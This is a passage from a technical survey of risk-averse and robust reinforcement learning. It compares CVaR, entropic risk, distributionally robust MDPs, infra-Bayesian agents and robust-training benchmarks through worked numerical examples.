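*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) considers this neutrality natural when an agent will run the same policy many times, because good and bad luck then average out. Over 1,000 ferry trips, the average payment has a standard error of 7 / √1,000, or 0.22, so it will almost certainly be between 8.3 and 9.7. But the error about the bridge does not average out. If the true success probability is 0.8, the average over 1,000 crossings settles near 4 instead of the expected 10, and the driver ends up with about 4,000 instead of the roughly 9,000 the ferry would have paid.

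Repetition also raises the ferry's score for a risk-averse driver. If the driver applies CVaR at level 0.5 to the total from 1,000 trips, the ferry scores about 8.8 per trip, well above the road. (Nested CVaR would still give 2.) The bridge still scores 10, so the driver still takes it. Repeating a decision makes this driver behave more like one who maximises expected return, but a driver who maximises expected return also trusts the nominal model.

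Luck averages out only for someone who collects the payments from many trips. If 1,000 drivers each take the ferry once, their employer can count on about 9 per trip, but roughly half the drivers get 2. Rigter describes a similar conflict in medicine, where an aggressive treatment may work best for most patients but seriously harm a few. The treatment may be better on average, but each patient goes through it only once. Rigter suggests that it could be even better to let patients choose based on their own view of the risks.

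More data affects the two drivers differently. After 89 successful crossings in a row, the robust driver can rule out success probabilities below 0.967 with 95% confidence. At 0.967 the bridge's mean is 9, the same as the ferry's, so one more success would make the robust driver switch to the bridge. More records of the ferry would only confirm that it gives a return of 2 half the time, so the risk-averse driver would still reject it for a single trip. With unlimited data, the robust driver's uncertainty set shrinks to the true model and the driver simply maximises expected return, while the risk-averse driver remains risk-averse.

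### Averaging over the models first

The table is arguably unfair to the risk-averse driver because it makes them use a nominal model that nobody should trust. If the driver knows that the success probability is between 0.8 and 1, they could first average over that range. If all values are equally likely, the chance of failure is 10%. The worst half of the bridge's outcomes is then a 10% chance of −20 and a 40% chance of 10, so the CVaR is 4. The driver would now choose the road, at 6, without searching for a worst model.

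Researchers have developed this idea into practical methods. Rigter maximises the CVaR of the return for an agent that updates a probability distribution over models as it learns. *RASR* (2022) also covers model uncertainty and random dynamics with one objective, using entropic risk and entropic value at risk. The objection is a good one, because a risk measure can respond to doubt about the model once that doubt is part of the probabilities. But the objection depends on assumptions that the robust driver didn't need.

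The policy depends most obviously on the choice of probabilities. Averaging favors the road only if the bridge's average chance of failure is above 1 in 15. A driver who is 50% sure that the bridge never fails, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the range, gets an average of 5%. The bridge's CVaR is then 7, so the driver takes the bridge. With little evidence, both sets of probabilities are defensible. Badings and colleagues raised the same difficulty about the car's mass.

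Averaging also gives the driver confidence after fewer crossings. If the driver starts with equal probabilities over the range, ten successful crossings are enough to raise the bridge's CVaR just above 6. A driver who used the lowest success probability consistent with the data at 95% confidence would need 44 successful crossings.

Averaging can also understate the risk of repeated failure, as it did for the farmer's sprayings. Over 1,000 crossings of a bridge whose success probability never changes, the average payment settles somewhere between 4 and 10, and its CVaR at level 0.5 is about 5.5. If each crossing has a newly drawn success probability, the average settles near 7 and the CVaR is about 6.8. So a driver who enters a 10% failure rate and treats the crossings as independent will prefer the bridge to the road, when for a real, unchanging bridge the road scores higher. (The ferry,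 at 8.8, beats both.)

Even without risk aversion, it can matter whether an unknown probability stays fixed or is redrawn at every step. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process gives a reward of 1 at each step and then continues with an unknown probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expected value is 1.39 if one probability applies throughout and 1.33 if a new one is drawn at every step. The value is higher with a single probability because a process that has already continued for several steps probably has a high chance of continuing again.

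Han and colleagues accept that one could combine the two kinds of uncertainty, but argue that keeping them separate makes the objective easier to interpret. Their example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure how incomes are distributed. Averaging over the possible distributions produces a blend that may not resemble any real society, and the objective becomes the average income of the poorest 5% of that blend. Suppose two distributions are equally likely, and everyone in the better one earns more than the poorest tenth in the worse one. The poorest 5% of the blend are then the poorest tenth of the worse distribution, so the policymaker ignores the poor in the better one.

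Han and colleagues instead calculate the average income of the poorest 5% under each distribution, then average the worst half of those results. With the same method, the bridge's CVaR at level 0.5 ranges from −2 to 10 across the models, and the worst half of that range averages 1, compared with 4 when the driver averages first. If the road's reward were only 3, a driver who averaged first would take the bridge, while a driver who used Han and colleagues' method would take the road.

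### Robust to wrong rewards, careless about bad luck

Protection against model errors need not reduce bad luck at all, as one widely used kind of learning method shows. Many algorithms keep an agent's behaviour varied by giving it a bonus for the entropy of its choice of actions. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies a bonus for the entropy of the states the agent visits, which encourages it to use many different good routes.

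They prove that this bonus exactly solves a robust problem in which the rewards are uncertain. For any policy,

min over r̃ in R of E[r̃] = E[r] + τ × (H(d) − log S) − ε,

where r is the nominal reward, d is the share of time the policy spends in each state, H(d) is the entropy of d, S is the number of states, and τ is the weight of the bonus. The set R contains the reward functions that the adversary may choose. If Δ(s) is the amount by which the adversary lowers the policy's average reward in state s, the condition for belonging to R is

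τ × log(average over all states of exp(Δ(s)/τ)) ≤ ε.

Suppose there are two states, with τ = 1 and ε = 0. If a policy spends 90% of its time in one state, the adversary does the most damage by lowering the reward there by 0.59 and raising it in the other state by 1.61, which reduces the policy's average reward by 0.37. A policy that divides its time equally loses nothing, because every change that R allows either raises its average reward or leaves it the same. The bonus therefore discourages the agent from relying on a few states whose rewards might be wrong.

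As the weight τ approaches 0, the adversary can lower the reward by at most ε in any state. As τ grows, the limit applies only to the average reduction across states, so the adversary can lower rewards most in the states the agent visits most often. A bonus for varied actions protects against a more limited adversary, which changes the rewards of the actions within each state regardless of how often the agent visits that state.

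For uncertain transitions, Ashlag and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the worst-case return. They show that an exact result is impossible, because no bonus that depends only on the policy and the nominal transitions can always equal the effect of the worst transitions in some set. If every state gives the same reward, the transitions don't affect the return, so the bonus has to be zero. But the bonus doesn't depend on the rewards, so it would have to be zero in every other problem too.

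The entropy bonus can still help when transitions change, as the experiments show. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents to cross an empty 8-by-8 grid, with no bonus, with a bonus for varied actions, or with a bonus for varied states. (The agents in the last group also received some bonus for varied actions, because training was unstable without it.) Each bonus was as large as possible without costing more than 5% of the return in the original grid. The tests then changed the environment:

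- When a large wall blocked part of the grid, the agents with the state bonus did clearly better than both other groups.
- When seven small obstacles appeared at random, both bonuses helped, and the action bonus had a slight advantage.
- When the goal moved to a random square, the action bonus helped and the state bonus helped more.

The state bonus also gave the best results when a simulated robot arm had to push a puck to a goal with a new obstacle blocking the usual path.

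These benefits depend on estimating the entropy from enough runs. With only a few runs per estimate, the state bonus could do worse than the action bonus. An agent can achieve high entropy in a single run by following one long route that visits many squares, but then it has no alternative when something blocks the route. Performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a developer who tested only there would miss the problem.

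Choosing between routes at random can make an agent more robust because its success no longer depends entirely on the model being right about one route. Suppose two routes are equally good in the nominal model, but a wall might block either one. An agent that always takes the same route may fail every time, whereas one that chooses by a coin toss succeeds in half its runs whichever route is blocked. The coin toss raises the agent's worst-case mean but makes its results vary from run to run.

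That extra variation may be very bad for a risk-averse agent. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for any weight on the bonus and any CVaR level, there is a problem in which the bonus lowers the CVaR of the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount. Their proof compares a certain payment with a gamble that has a slightly lower mean. Suppose the certain payment is 10, and the gamble loses 1,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays about 122, for a mean of 9.99. An agent without the bonus always takes the 10. With the bonus, the difference of 0.01 hardly matters, so the agent gambles about half the time and loses 1,000 in about 5% of runs. Its CVaR at level 0.1 is about −495, compared with 10 for the agent without the bonus. A larger loss, offset by a larger prize, can make this gap arbitrarily large.

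The experiments measured average performance and success rates, so they don't show how often such losses occur in practice. An entropy bonus can also reduce risk, so the theorem doesn't mean that these bonuses generally increase it. If the gamble's mean were 10.01 instead of 9.99, the ordinary agent would gamble every time and have a CVaR of −1,000, while the agent with the bonus would still gamble about half the time and have a CVaR of about −495. The bonus can raise or lower the CVaR because it depends on how evenly the agent spreads its behaviour, not on how much the agent could lose.

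## What does "distributionally robust" add to a robust MDP?

In most current reinforcement learning papers, "distributionally robust" only describes the uncertainty set of a robust MDP. A transition kernel is a collection of probability distributions, so an agent that allows for every kernel near the nominal one is robust over distributions. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the term this way, as does the work on divergence balls described earlier.

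"Distributionally robust" has an older, different meaning in Xu and Mannor's *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), where the agent has some idea of how likely each model is but does not fully trust it. The agent therefore has a set of priors, each a probability distribution over models, and maximises its expected return under the worst prior. For the factory machine from earlier, this set would contain distributions over the break probability, whereas the set in most current papers would contain distributions over the machine's next state (working or broken).

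### Agents that trust their prior

In the simplest case, the agent has one prior over models and trusts it. It can average over chance within each model and then apply a risk measure across the models, as the driver did when applying CVaR to the bridge's mean returns.

Benyamine and colleagues put many such objectives into one framework. Take their two-state process from the previous section, which pays 1 at each step and continues with an unknown probability x, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. For a known x, the expected return is 1 / (1 − γx). With a discount factor of 0.9, it ranges from 1 to 10 depending on the model. If x stays the same throughout the run, the objectives give these values:

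| Objective | What it measures here | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | The most favourable model | 10 |
| Average | The mean over all models | 2.56 |
| Percentile | The return that 90% of models reach | 1.10 |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | The mean over the worst tenth of models | 1.05 |
| Worst case | The least favourable model | 1 |

Optimizing for the worst case gives the ordinary robust MDP, while optimizing for the average gives what researchers call a multi-model MDP, among other names. Delage and Mannor proposed the percentile objective in 2010 as a less extreme alternative to the worst case, and later work replaced the percentile with CVaR or a blend of CVaR and the average.

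### Why the Bellman equation rarely works

An agent that wants to plan with a Bellman equation has much less choice. If nature redraws x at every step instead of drawing it once, the process always continues with an average probability of one half, so

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V,

which gives 1.82 instead of 2.56. Putting 2.56 into the right-hand side gives 2.15, so the equation fails when x is drawn only once. The equation has no way to take into account that a process which is still running probably has a high x. The worst case is 1 and the best case is 10 whether or not x changes, and both satisfy the equation.

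Benyamine and colleagues prove that if the model stays the same, the Bellman equation holds in general only for the worst case and the best case. If the model is redrawn at every step, the equation also holds for the average. The theorem covers every monotone, non-constant risk measure that is law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on how likely each value is and not on which model produces it. CVaR, percentiles and entropic risk all meet these conditions.

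The proof first shows that the Bellman equation is right only if the risk measure of a sum of independent quantities equals the sum of their measures. For example, suppose a run moves to state A or state B with equal probability. Each state gives a reward of 10 with its own unknown probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The expected reward in each state then has a 10th percentile of 1, so the equation without discounting gives the run a value of 1. But the two states are unlikely to both be bad, so the 10th percentile of the run's expected reward is 2.24. For CVaR at level 0.1, the equation gives 0.5, while the correct value is 1.49.

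Entropic risk passes that test but fails with discounting. With β = 1, the expected payment in state A has an entropic risk of 2.30. Discounting the payment by 0.9 should lower the risk to 2.07, but it lowers it only to 2.20.

Mu and colleagues (2024) proved that any monotone measure that adds up correctly is a weighted average of entropic risk measures with different values of β. The discounting requirement then rules out everything except the worst case, the mean, the best case and blends of them. Blends fail because the equation multiplies an uncertain probability by the uncertain value of the next state, so the measure of a product must equal the product of the measures. For example, an equal blend of the worst case and the mean assigns 0.25 to a quantity uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It should therefore assign 0.0625 to the product of two such independent quantities, but it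 assigns 0.125.

A second theorem drops monotonicity and assumes instead that a small change in the distribution of values causes only a small change in the measure. The mean is then the only measure that meets the requirements, and it does so only if the model is redrawn. The two earlier requirements imply that a quantity has the same score as the average of many independent copies of it. With enough copies, that average is almost certain to be close to the mean, so the score must be the mean.

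These results concern equations that must hold in every problem with convex, state-rectangular uncertainty. Without that restriction, even the robust Bellman equation can fail. A percentile satisfies the Bellman equation in the two-state example, and it may do so in other particular problems.

When the Bellman equation fails, the problem is usually also computationally difficult. The table shows the results Benyamine and colleagues report for a fixed discount factor. The uncertainty sets in the first two rows are convex and rectangular.

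| Objective over models | Model drawn once | Model redrawn at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Equation holds, polynomial time | Equation holds, polynomial time |
| Best case | Equation holds, polynomial time | Equation holds, polynomial time |
| Average | Equation fails, NP-hard | Equation holds, polynomial time |
| Percentile | Equation fails, NP-hard | Equation fails, NP-hard |

Le Tallec showed in 2007 that finding the policy with the best average return across models is NP-hard, even with just two equally likely models. Nobody knows whether a fast exact method exists for optimizing CVaR or entropic risk over models.

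An agent can get around the theorem by adding information to the state, as planners do for static CVaR, or by using a nested risk measure. It can also improve a policy directly with gradient steps, but the best policy may need to remember past states, which the policies in these methods often cannot do.

### Guarding against a wrong prior

Xu and Mannor's approach keeps the Bellman equation and still uses some information about probabilities, expressed as nested sets of models, each with a minimum probability of containing the true model. Suppose the factory is certain that its machine's break probability under hard running is at most 0.2, and at least 90% confident that it is at most 0.1. The worst prior consistent with these beliefs puts 90% on a break probability of 0.1 and 10% on 0.2, for a mean of 0.11.

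If nature redraws the break probability at every step, only this mean matters. Running the machine hard is then worth at least 50.3, compared with 48.3 for running it gently. A factory using an ordinary robust MDP would ignore the 90%, plan for a break probability of 0.2 and run the machine gently.

Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, restate the general result. If the uncertainty is independent between states and each visit to a state gets a fresh draw, a policy's expected return under a prior equals its return under that prior's mean model. The problem is therefore an ordinary robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the mean models of all the allowed priors. For the factory, this set runs from 0 to 0.11 instead of 0 to 0.2. So the set of priors adds a principled way to shrink the uncertainty set, and existing algorithms can solve the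 resulting robust MDP.

If the factory knows only the outer limit of 0.2, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. If the set contains just one prior, the factory maximises its average return over the models. Bäuerle and Glauner place approaches with nested confidence sets between the Bayesian and robust ones, because the agent uses prior information without committing to a full prior.

Assuming fresh draws can change the decision. Suppose the factory is only 80% confident that the break probability is at most 0.1. The worst mean break probability is then 0.12 and hard running scores 48.1, so the factory chooses gentle running. But if the break probability depends on the steel in the machine, it never changes. Under the same prior, hard running is then worth 52.6 with probability 0.8 and 35.7 with probability 0.2, an average of 49.2, so the factory should have run the machine hard.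 Yu and Xu acknowledge that a fixed model is statistically more attractive but hard to solve, so they treat repeated visits to a state as visits to different states.

Nested sets also work better when the likely values cluster around one point than when they form separate groups. For example, if the steel came from one of two suppliers, the break probability might be near 0.05 or near 0.2 but not in between. Yu and Xu allow a separate set around each value, along with limits on the mean and variance. In their simulations of machine replacement and path planning, their approach did better than the nominal, robust and nested-set approaches. Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, combine the limits on means and variances with sets of priors within some Wasserstein distance of a reference prior. An agent can estimate the reference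 prior from data. Chen, Yu and Haskell's method also requires the uncertainty to be independent between states.

That requirement explains why Xu and Mannor's problem is tractable while CVaR over models has no Bellman equation. CVaR over models is a worst case over priors, because an adversary may multiply any model's probability by up to 1/α. But a model covers every state, so the adversary has one budget for all of them. In the example with states A and B, it cannot make both states as bad as possible, and the score is 1.49. If it had a separate budget for each state, as in Xu and Mannor's formulation, the score would be 0.5 and the Bellman equation would be correct.

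### Caution about the model and about luck

An agent with any of these objectives is still risk-neutral about chance within each model. *RASR* applies entropic risk both to this chance and to uncertainty about which model is correct. The agent computes the entropic risk of the return under each model, then takes the entropic risk of those values over the prior. Because entropic risk has the tower property, the result equals the entropic risk of the return with both uncertainties combined.

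With entropic risk, planning is easier when the agent is averse to chance as well as to model error. An agent that applies entropic risk to models but averages over chance has no Bellman equation on the original states. *RASR* applies entropic risk to both, which merges them into one risk calculation. Dynamic programming then works as it does for ordinary entropic risk, including the extension to entropic value at risk.

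The drawback is again the assumption that nature redraws the model at every step. Under that assumption, *RASR* gives the same policy as entropic risk applied to the mean model, so doubt about the model has no separate effect. For example, a factory manager who is certain that the break probability is 0.1 acts the same as one whose prior only averages 0.1.

Redrawing the model at every step can hide a large risk. Suppose half of a supplier's machines earn 10 at every step and the other half never earn anything. Over ten steps without discounting, a machine of unknown quality returns either 0 or 100. Its entropic risk at β = 0.1, where higher is better, is 6.9. If its quality is redrawn at every step, the machine instead earns 10 about half the time, and its entropic risk is 38.0. *RASR* uses the redrawn model because it is easier to optimise, and leaves fixed models to later work.

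Rigter's Bayes-adaptive method does handle a fixed model. It includes the agent's current beliefs about the model in the state, and the agent updates them after every transition. In the example, a single step would show whether the machine works, and the agent could plan what to do after finding out. There are so many possible beliefs that exact methods work only for very small problems, so Rigter uses a tree search that samples possible futures.

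*One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), also a chapter of Rigter's thesis, applies the idea to larger problems where the agent has only a fixed set of past data. An agent that learns a model from such data and optimises a policy in it tends to exploit the model's errors where the data are sparse. To prevent this, the method reweights the model's predicted outcomes so that bad ones occur more often, for example according to CVaR at level 0.1. The agent then trains its policy on these pessimistic predictions.

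The method can represent both kinds of uncertainty through the spread of the predictions. Suppose every plausible model predicts that one action leads to a state worth 2 or 18 with equal chance. For another action, half of the models predict 2 with certainty and the other half predict 18. If the agent pools the predictions, both actions have the same distribution of values and the same CVaR. A single risk measure therefore discourages the agent both from gambling and from relying on parts of the model that the data do not support. However, the agent cannot accept risk from chance while guarding against model errors, as a firm with thousands of customers might want to do.

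### Caution that fades with data

A prior can also tell the agent when to stop being cautious. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that updates its prior with data and applies CVaR over models at every step. With r(s, a) as the expected reward, the Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of CVaR over models of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) }.

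The sum averages over next states, so the agent is risk-neutral about random transitions. CVaR applies only to the uncertainty about P and r. The equation holds because the risk measure is nested.

Wang and Zhou prove that, for a fixed policy, this value is on average lower than the true one by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. In the notation used here, the loss at each step is roughly

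γ × c(α) × σ / √N,

where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value (for N observations of the action in question). The factor c(α) depends only on the CVaR level. It is 0 at α = 1, about 0.8 at α = 0.5 and about 1.8 at α = 0.1. The losses from all future steps then add up, with discounting. There is also a random error of the same order, which can go either way.

Suppose the factory's machine has broken after 10% of the steps on which it ran hard. At α = 0.5, the agent plans for the average of the worse half of plausible break probabilities. Ignoring the small influence of the initial prior, this average is about 0.124 after 100 observations. Hard running is then worth about 47, so the factory runs the machine gently. After 400 observations, the average is about 0.112 and hard running is worth about 50, so the factory switches to running the machine hard.

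But a factory that always runs its machine gently would never make those 400 observations. To deal with this, Wang and Zhou's learning algorithm draws a limited number of models from the agent's current beliefs and computes CVaR over those. Sometimes the draws are favourable, so the agent runs the machine hard and learns from the result. More cautious agents use more draws, which makes such experiments rarer. Wang and Zhou prove that the average reward lost per round while learning goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

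The proof assumes that the true model belongs to the family of models the agent considers. This is easy to satisfy for a small table of transition probabilities, since the family can include every possible table. The assumption is much stronger when the environment contains people, markets or other learning agents.

### The case against any prior

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to challenge that assumption. An agent is part of the world it is trying to model, along with other systems at least as complicated as itself, so no set of hypotheses it can compute with will include an exact description of that world. Bayesian updating still produces probabilities, but they can concentrate on a wrong model.

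A set of models defined by a partial description avoids some of this difficulty. For example, the description "this option pays off at least 40% of the time" is true of many mechanisms, including ones too complicated for the agent to describe. An infra-Bayesian agent can combine such sets with ordinary probabilities by averaging over the uncertainties for which it has a prior and taking the worst case over the rest, called Knightian uncertainty.

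The agent also needs a way to learn, because updating each model separately and then taking the worst case can make it abandon its plan. Suppose a signal appears with probability one half, and if it appears, the agent can take a certain 4 or gamble. Under one model, the gamble pays 0 and the agent gets 10 if there is no signal. Under the other, the gamble pays 10 and the agent gets 0 if there is no signal. Planning to gamble has an expected return of 5 under both models, while planning to take the 4 has a worst-case expected return of 2, so the agent plans to gamble. But once the signal appears, the gamble's worst case is 0, and an agent that considers only future returns takes the 4.

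Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this reversal by adding an offset to each model. The offset is the expected return from the branches that did not happen, which is 5 under the first model and 0 under the second. The gamble then still scores 5 under both, so the agent keeps to its plan. To stay consistent when one unknown model links different branches, the agent has to count rewards it can no longer receive. A rectangular robust MDP avoids this conflict by assuming that the branches are not linked.

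*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) presents a first working version of an infra-Bayesian agent. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change arbitrarily between rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second option, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. It can lose at most 0.3 per round on average compared with the better option, whereas an agent that always picks the first can lose 0.5.

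Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Some of these agents pick the first option, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would pick the second option too. The experiment therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice can depend on the prior, which the stated limits do not determine, but it does not show that every reasonable prior leads to a worse choice.

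In a second experiment, the agent can learn. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-looking option also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which option gives the reward of 1 more often, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The table shows results for agents that always choose the option they currently rate highest. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true world.

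| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each choice of the worse option in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing it 99 times.

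The Bayesian also fails only if its prior is extremely wrong. The regret figures imply that the trap loses 1,000 about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, a Bayesian who knew which option gave a reward more often would avoid the trap if it put the chance of a risky world above about 4%. A prior of one half would have been cautious enough, even though it is also far from 99%.

More importantly, neither experiment tests the main argument for infra-Bayesianism. In both, the true environment is one the agent allows for, so the results provide little evidence about how it would perform in a world too complex for it to model. The implementation handles only problems with few possible outcomes, few hypotheses and no changing state. Aryal and colleagues leave decisions over several steps to future work. In the worst case, the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

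## Does training for risk aversion make a policy robust, or the reverse?

Because CVaR equals a worst case over a set of models, a policy that maximises it should tolerate some errors in the model. Experiments with neural networks suggest that such policies do, especially when training already varies the physics that the model might get wrong. There is much less evidence on whether robust training protects against bad luck, because these experiments rarely measure that.

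### How the main methods work

Most of the standard methods date from 2016 to 2022. To see how they differ, suppose a walking robot can learn a fast gait or a slow one, and its designers don't know whether the floor will be dry, damp or icy. The fast gait has a return of 100 on a dry floor, 90 on a damp one and 20 on ice. The slow gait has returns of 65, 65 and 60. Assume that each gait's return on a given floor is the same in every run.

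| Method | Floors in training | What it maximises | Fast gait | Slow gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Dry | Mean return | 100 | 65 |
| CVaR policy gradient | Dry | Mean of the worst runs | 100 | 65 |
| Domain randomisation | All three | Mean over floors | 70 | 63.3 |
| EPOpt, worst third | All three | Mean of the worst runs | 20 | 60 |
| M2TD3 | All three | Return on the worst floor | 20 | 60 |

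Domain randomisation, which became popular around 2017, draws new simulator settings for each training run and maximises the average return. It accounts for uncertainty about the model but is neutral towards that uncertainty, so good returns under some settings can offset a terrible return under another.

Max-min methods such as M2TD3 (2022) train the policy against the worst settings within limits the designer chooses. RARL, or robust adversarial reinforcement learning (2017), trains a second agent to push the robot with limited forces. The second agent's reward is the robot's loss, and the two take turns learning. The table omits RARL because the gait it would select depends on whether the pushes upset the fast gait as much as ice does.

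CVaR policy gradients address luck. A policy gradient method makes actions more likely if they occur in runs with high scores. In the version that Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, build on, the score of a run with return G is

G − (λ/α) × max(z − G, 0),

where z is the estimated value at risk and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With z = 100, λ = 1 and α = 0.25, a run with a return of 120 keeps its score of 120, but a run with a return of 80 scores 0. In the example, every run on the dry floor is the same, so this method picks the fast gait at every α.

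EPOpt (2016) applies the same idea to a collection of simulators. It runs the policy in many sampled simulators and learns only from the worst fraction of the runs. If that fraction is 1, EPOpt is domain randomisation, and as the fraction shrinks, EPOpt approaches a max-min method. In the example, it picks the slow gait for any fraction below about 0.81. A run can be among the worst because the simulator was difficult or because the run was unlucky, and EPOpt treats both cases the same way.

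A CVaR policy gradient trained with randomised physics is a form of EPOpt. When a risk-averse policy turns out to be robust, it matters whether its training varied the physics.

### A benchmark of robust algorithms

*RobustRLlib*, released in October 2026, covers 17 robust algorithms, compared with four, by its count, in RRLS, a 2024 benchmark for continuous control. Its main comparison runs 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. It trains five policies per algorithm from different random seeds and tests them under 220 changed conditions, split equally between algorithms that learn by acting and algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the changes to gravity, body shape and motor strength range from 10% to 40%. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to random actions and 100 to an expert policy.

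Robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points more under the most severe, while the scores of both groups fell. Some of this lead comes from the standard algorithms on which the robust ones build. The table separates the two effects. ("Online" algorithms learn by acting, and "offline" ones from a fixed dataset.)

| Type of robust algorithm | Lead over the average standard algorithm | Lead over its own base algorithm |
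|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule or inputs | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, changes the physics or adds forces | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, changes the data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are statistically indistinguishable from zero. That column excludes algorithms with no matching base, so two of its entries are based on a single algorithm. Comparing these methods with a weak baseline would have made them look far better than they are.

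Domain randomisation combined with SAC, a standard algorithm that also rewards varied actions, did best when the physics changed. Its training on the walking robots varied the physics by up to 10%, so the mildest tests were at the edge of its training range. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that distorts the robot's observations, did best under sensor noise and disturbed actions. But its longer training (about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for its base algorithm, PPO, or proximal policy optimisation) or its memory of the last 100 steps could account for part of its lead.

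*RobustRLlib* leaves open whether risk-based methods match robust ones. Its main comparison includes no algorithm that maximises the CVaR of the return or penalises its variance, and it omits M2TD3 and EPOpt. The closest method it tests is RAMU, which guards against model errors by applying a risk measure to several perturbed versions of the next state. RAMU appears only in tests of a humanoid robot walking and a robot arm opening a drawer. RAMU and another method with safety constraints, SPiDR, were the only ones to combine good performance with safety on both tasks, and SPiDR was the stronger. However, RAMU trained only under nominal conditions, while SPiDR trained with varied physics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the risk measure.

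The scoring also favours some training objectives over others. The benchmark averages returns over many changed environments, which is close to what domain randomisation maximises. RARL is designed to raise the worst-case return, and an average may not show whether it does.

### Maximising CVaR with fixed physics

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) tested the link more directly in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, AD-RRL, trains in a simulator whose physics never changes and uses CVaR to seek robustness. It learns a diffusion model, a neural network that produces data by gradually removing noise, and uses it to generate short synthetic runs. AD-RRL steers the model towards runs with low returns, then trains the policy on them.

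The steering multiplies the probability of a run by roughly exp(−c × return), as the adversary behind entropic risk does. A limit on c keeps the multiplier below 1/α, as CVaR requires. The imagined runs last only 10 steps, so in practice the adversary gets a new budget every 10 steps. This makes AD-RRL more like nested CVaR than like the static CVaR that Foffano and colleagues derive it from, so it may protect better against lasting errors, such as a robot that is always heavier than expected.

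Foffano and colleagues trained policies for five simulated tasks, then changed properties such as mass, friction, gravity and motor strength. In most tests, AD-RRL had a mean return at least as high as every other method's. PolyGRAD, which uses the same kind of diffusion model without the steering, did slightly better than AD-RRL on the unchanged Hopper task but worse when the physics changed, so the steering probably made the policy more robust.

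The comparisons with established robust methods are less convincing, judging by the mean returns in the unchanged simulators. CPPO adds a constraint on CVaR to PPO, and DR-PPO adds domain randomisation.

| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 |
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 |
| CPPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 |
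| DR-PPO | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 |

M2TD3 barely learned the Hopper task, so its results there are weak evidence about max-min training in general. DR-PPO and the successful baseline in *RobustRLlib* are both called domain randomisation, but they train the agent on very different problems. DR-PPO used Hopper masses from 0.5 to 6.5, a thirteenfold range, while the *RobustRLlib* baseline used a range of plus or minus 10%.

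Foffano and colleagues took the code for M2TD3 and CPPO from public repositories and describe no separate tuning of the baselines beyond setting some ranges. In a second comparison, they gave the simpler methods twice as many training steps. AD-RRL was still better or equal on average, but M2TD3 overtook it on Walker when the physics changed. AD-RRL also took much longer to train, nearly four days on a data-centre GPU compared with about half an hour on a laptop for PPO.

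AD-RRL's returns fell under some extreme changes, such as a much heavier cart in a balancing task. Foffano and colleagues suggest that the runs it generates for training rarely resemble these cases because they remain plausible under the original physics. This explanation is consistent with the limit on what CVaR's adversary can do.

The results of all the tests with changed physics are mean returns. They are evidence that a CVaR-based method can improve robustness, but they don't show whether AD-RRL improved in its worst runs, which are what CVaR measures.

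### Adding CVaR to varied training

Zeng and Dixit trained a four-legged robot to walk at a given speed, using 2,048 simulated copies on flat ground. Their algorithm maximises the mean return while trying to keep the CVaR above a floor that follows the current value at risk, and so rises as the policy improves. CVaR can't exceed value at risk, so the policy usually falls short of the floor and the penalty for bad runs stays active.

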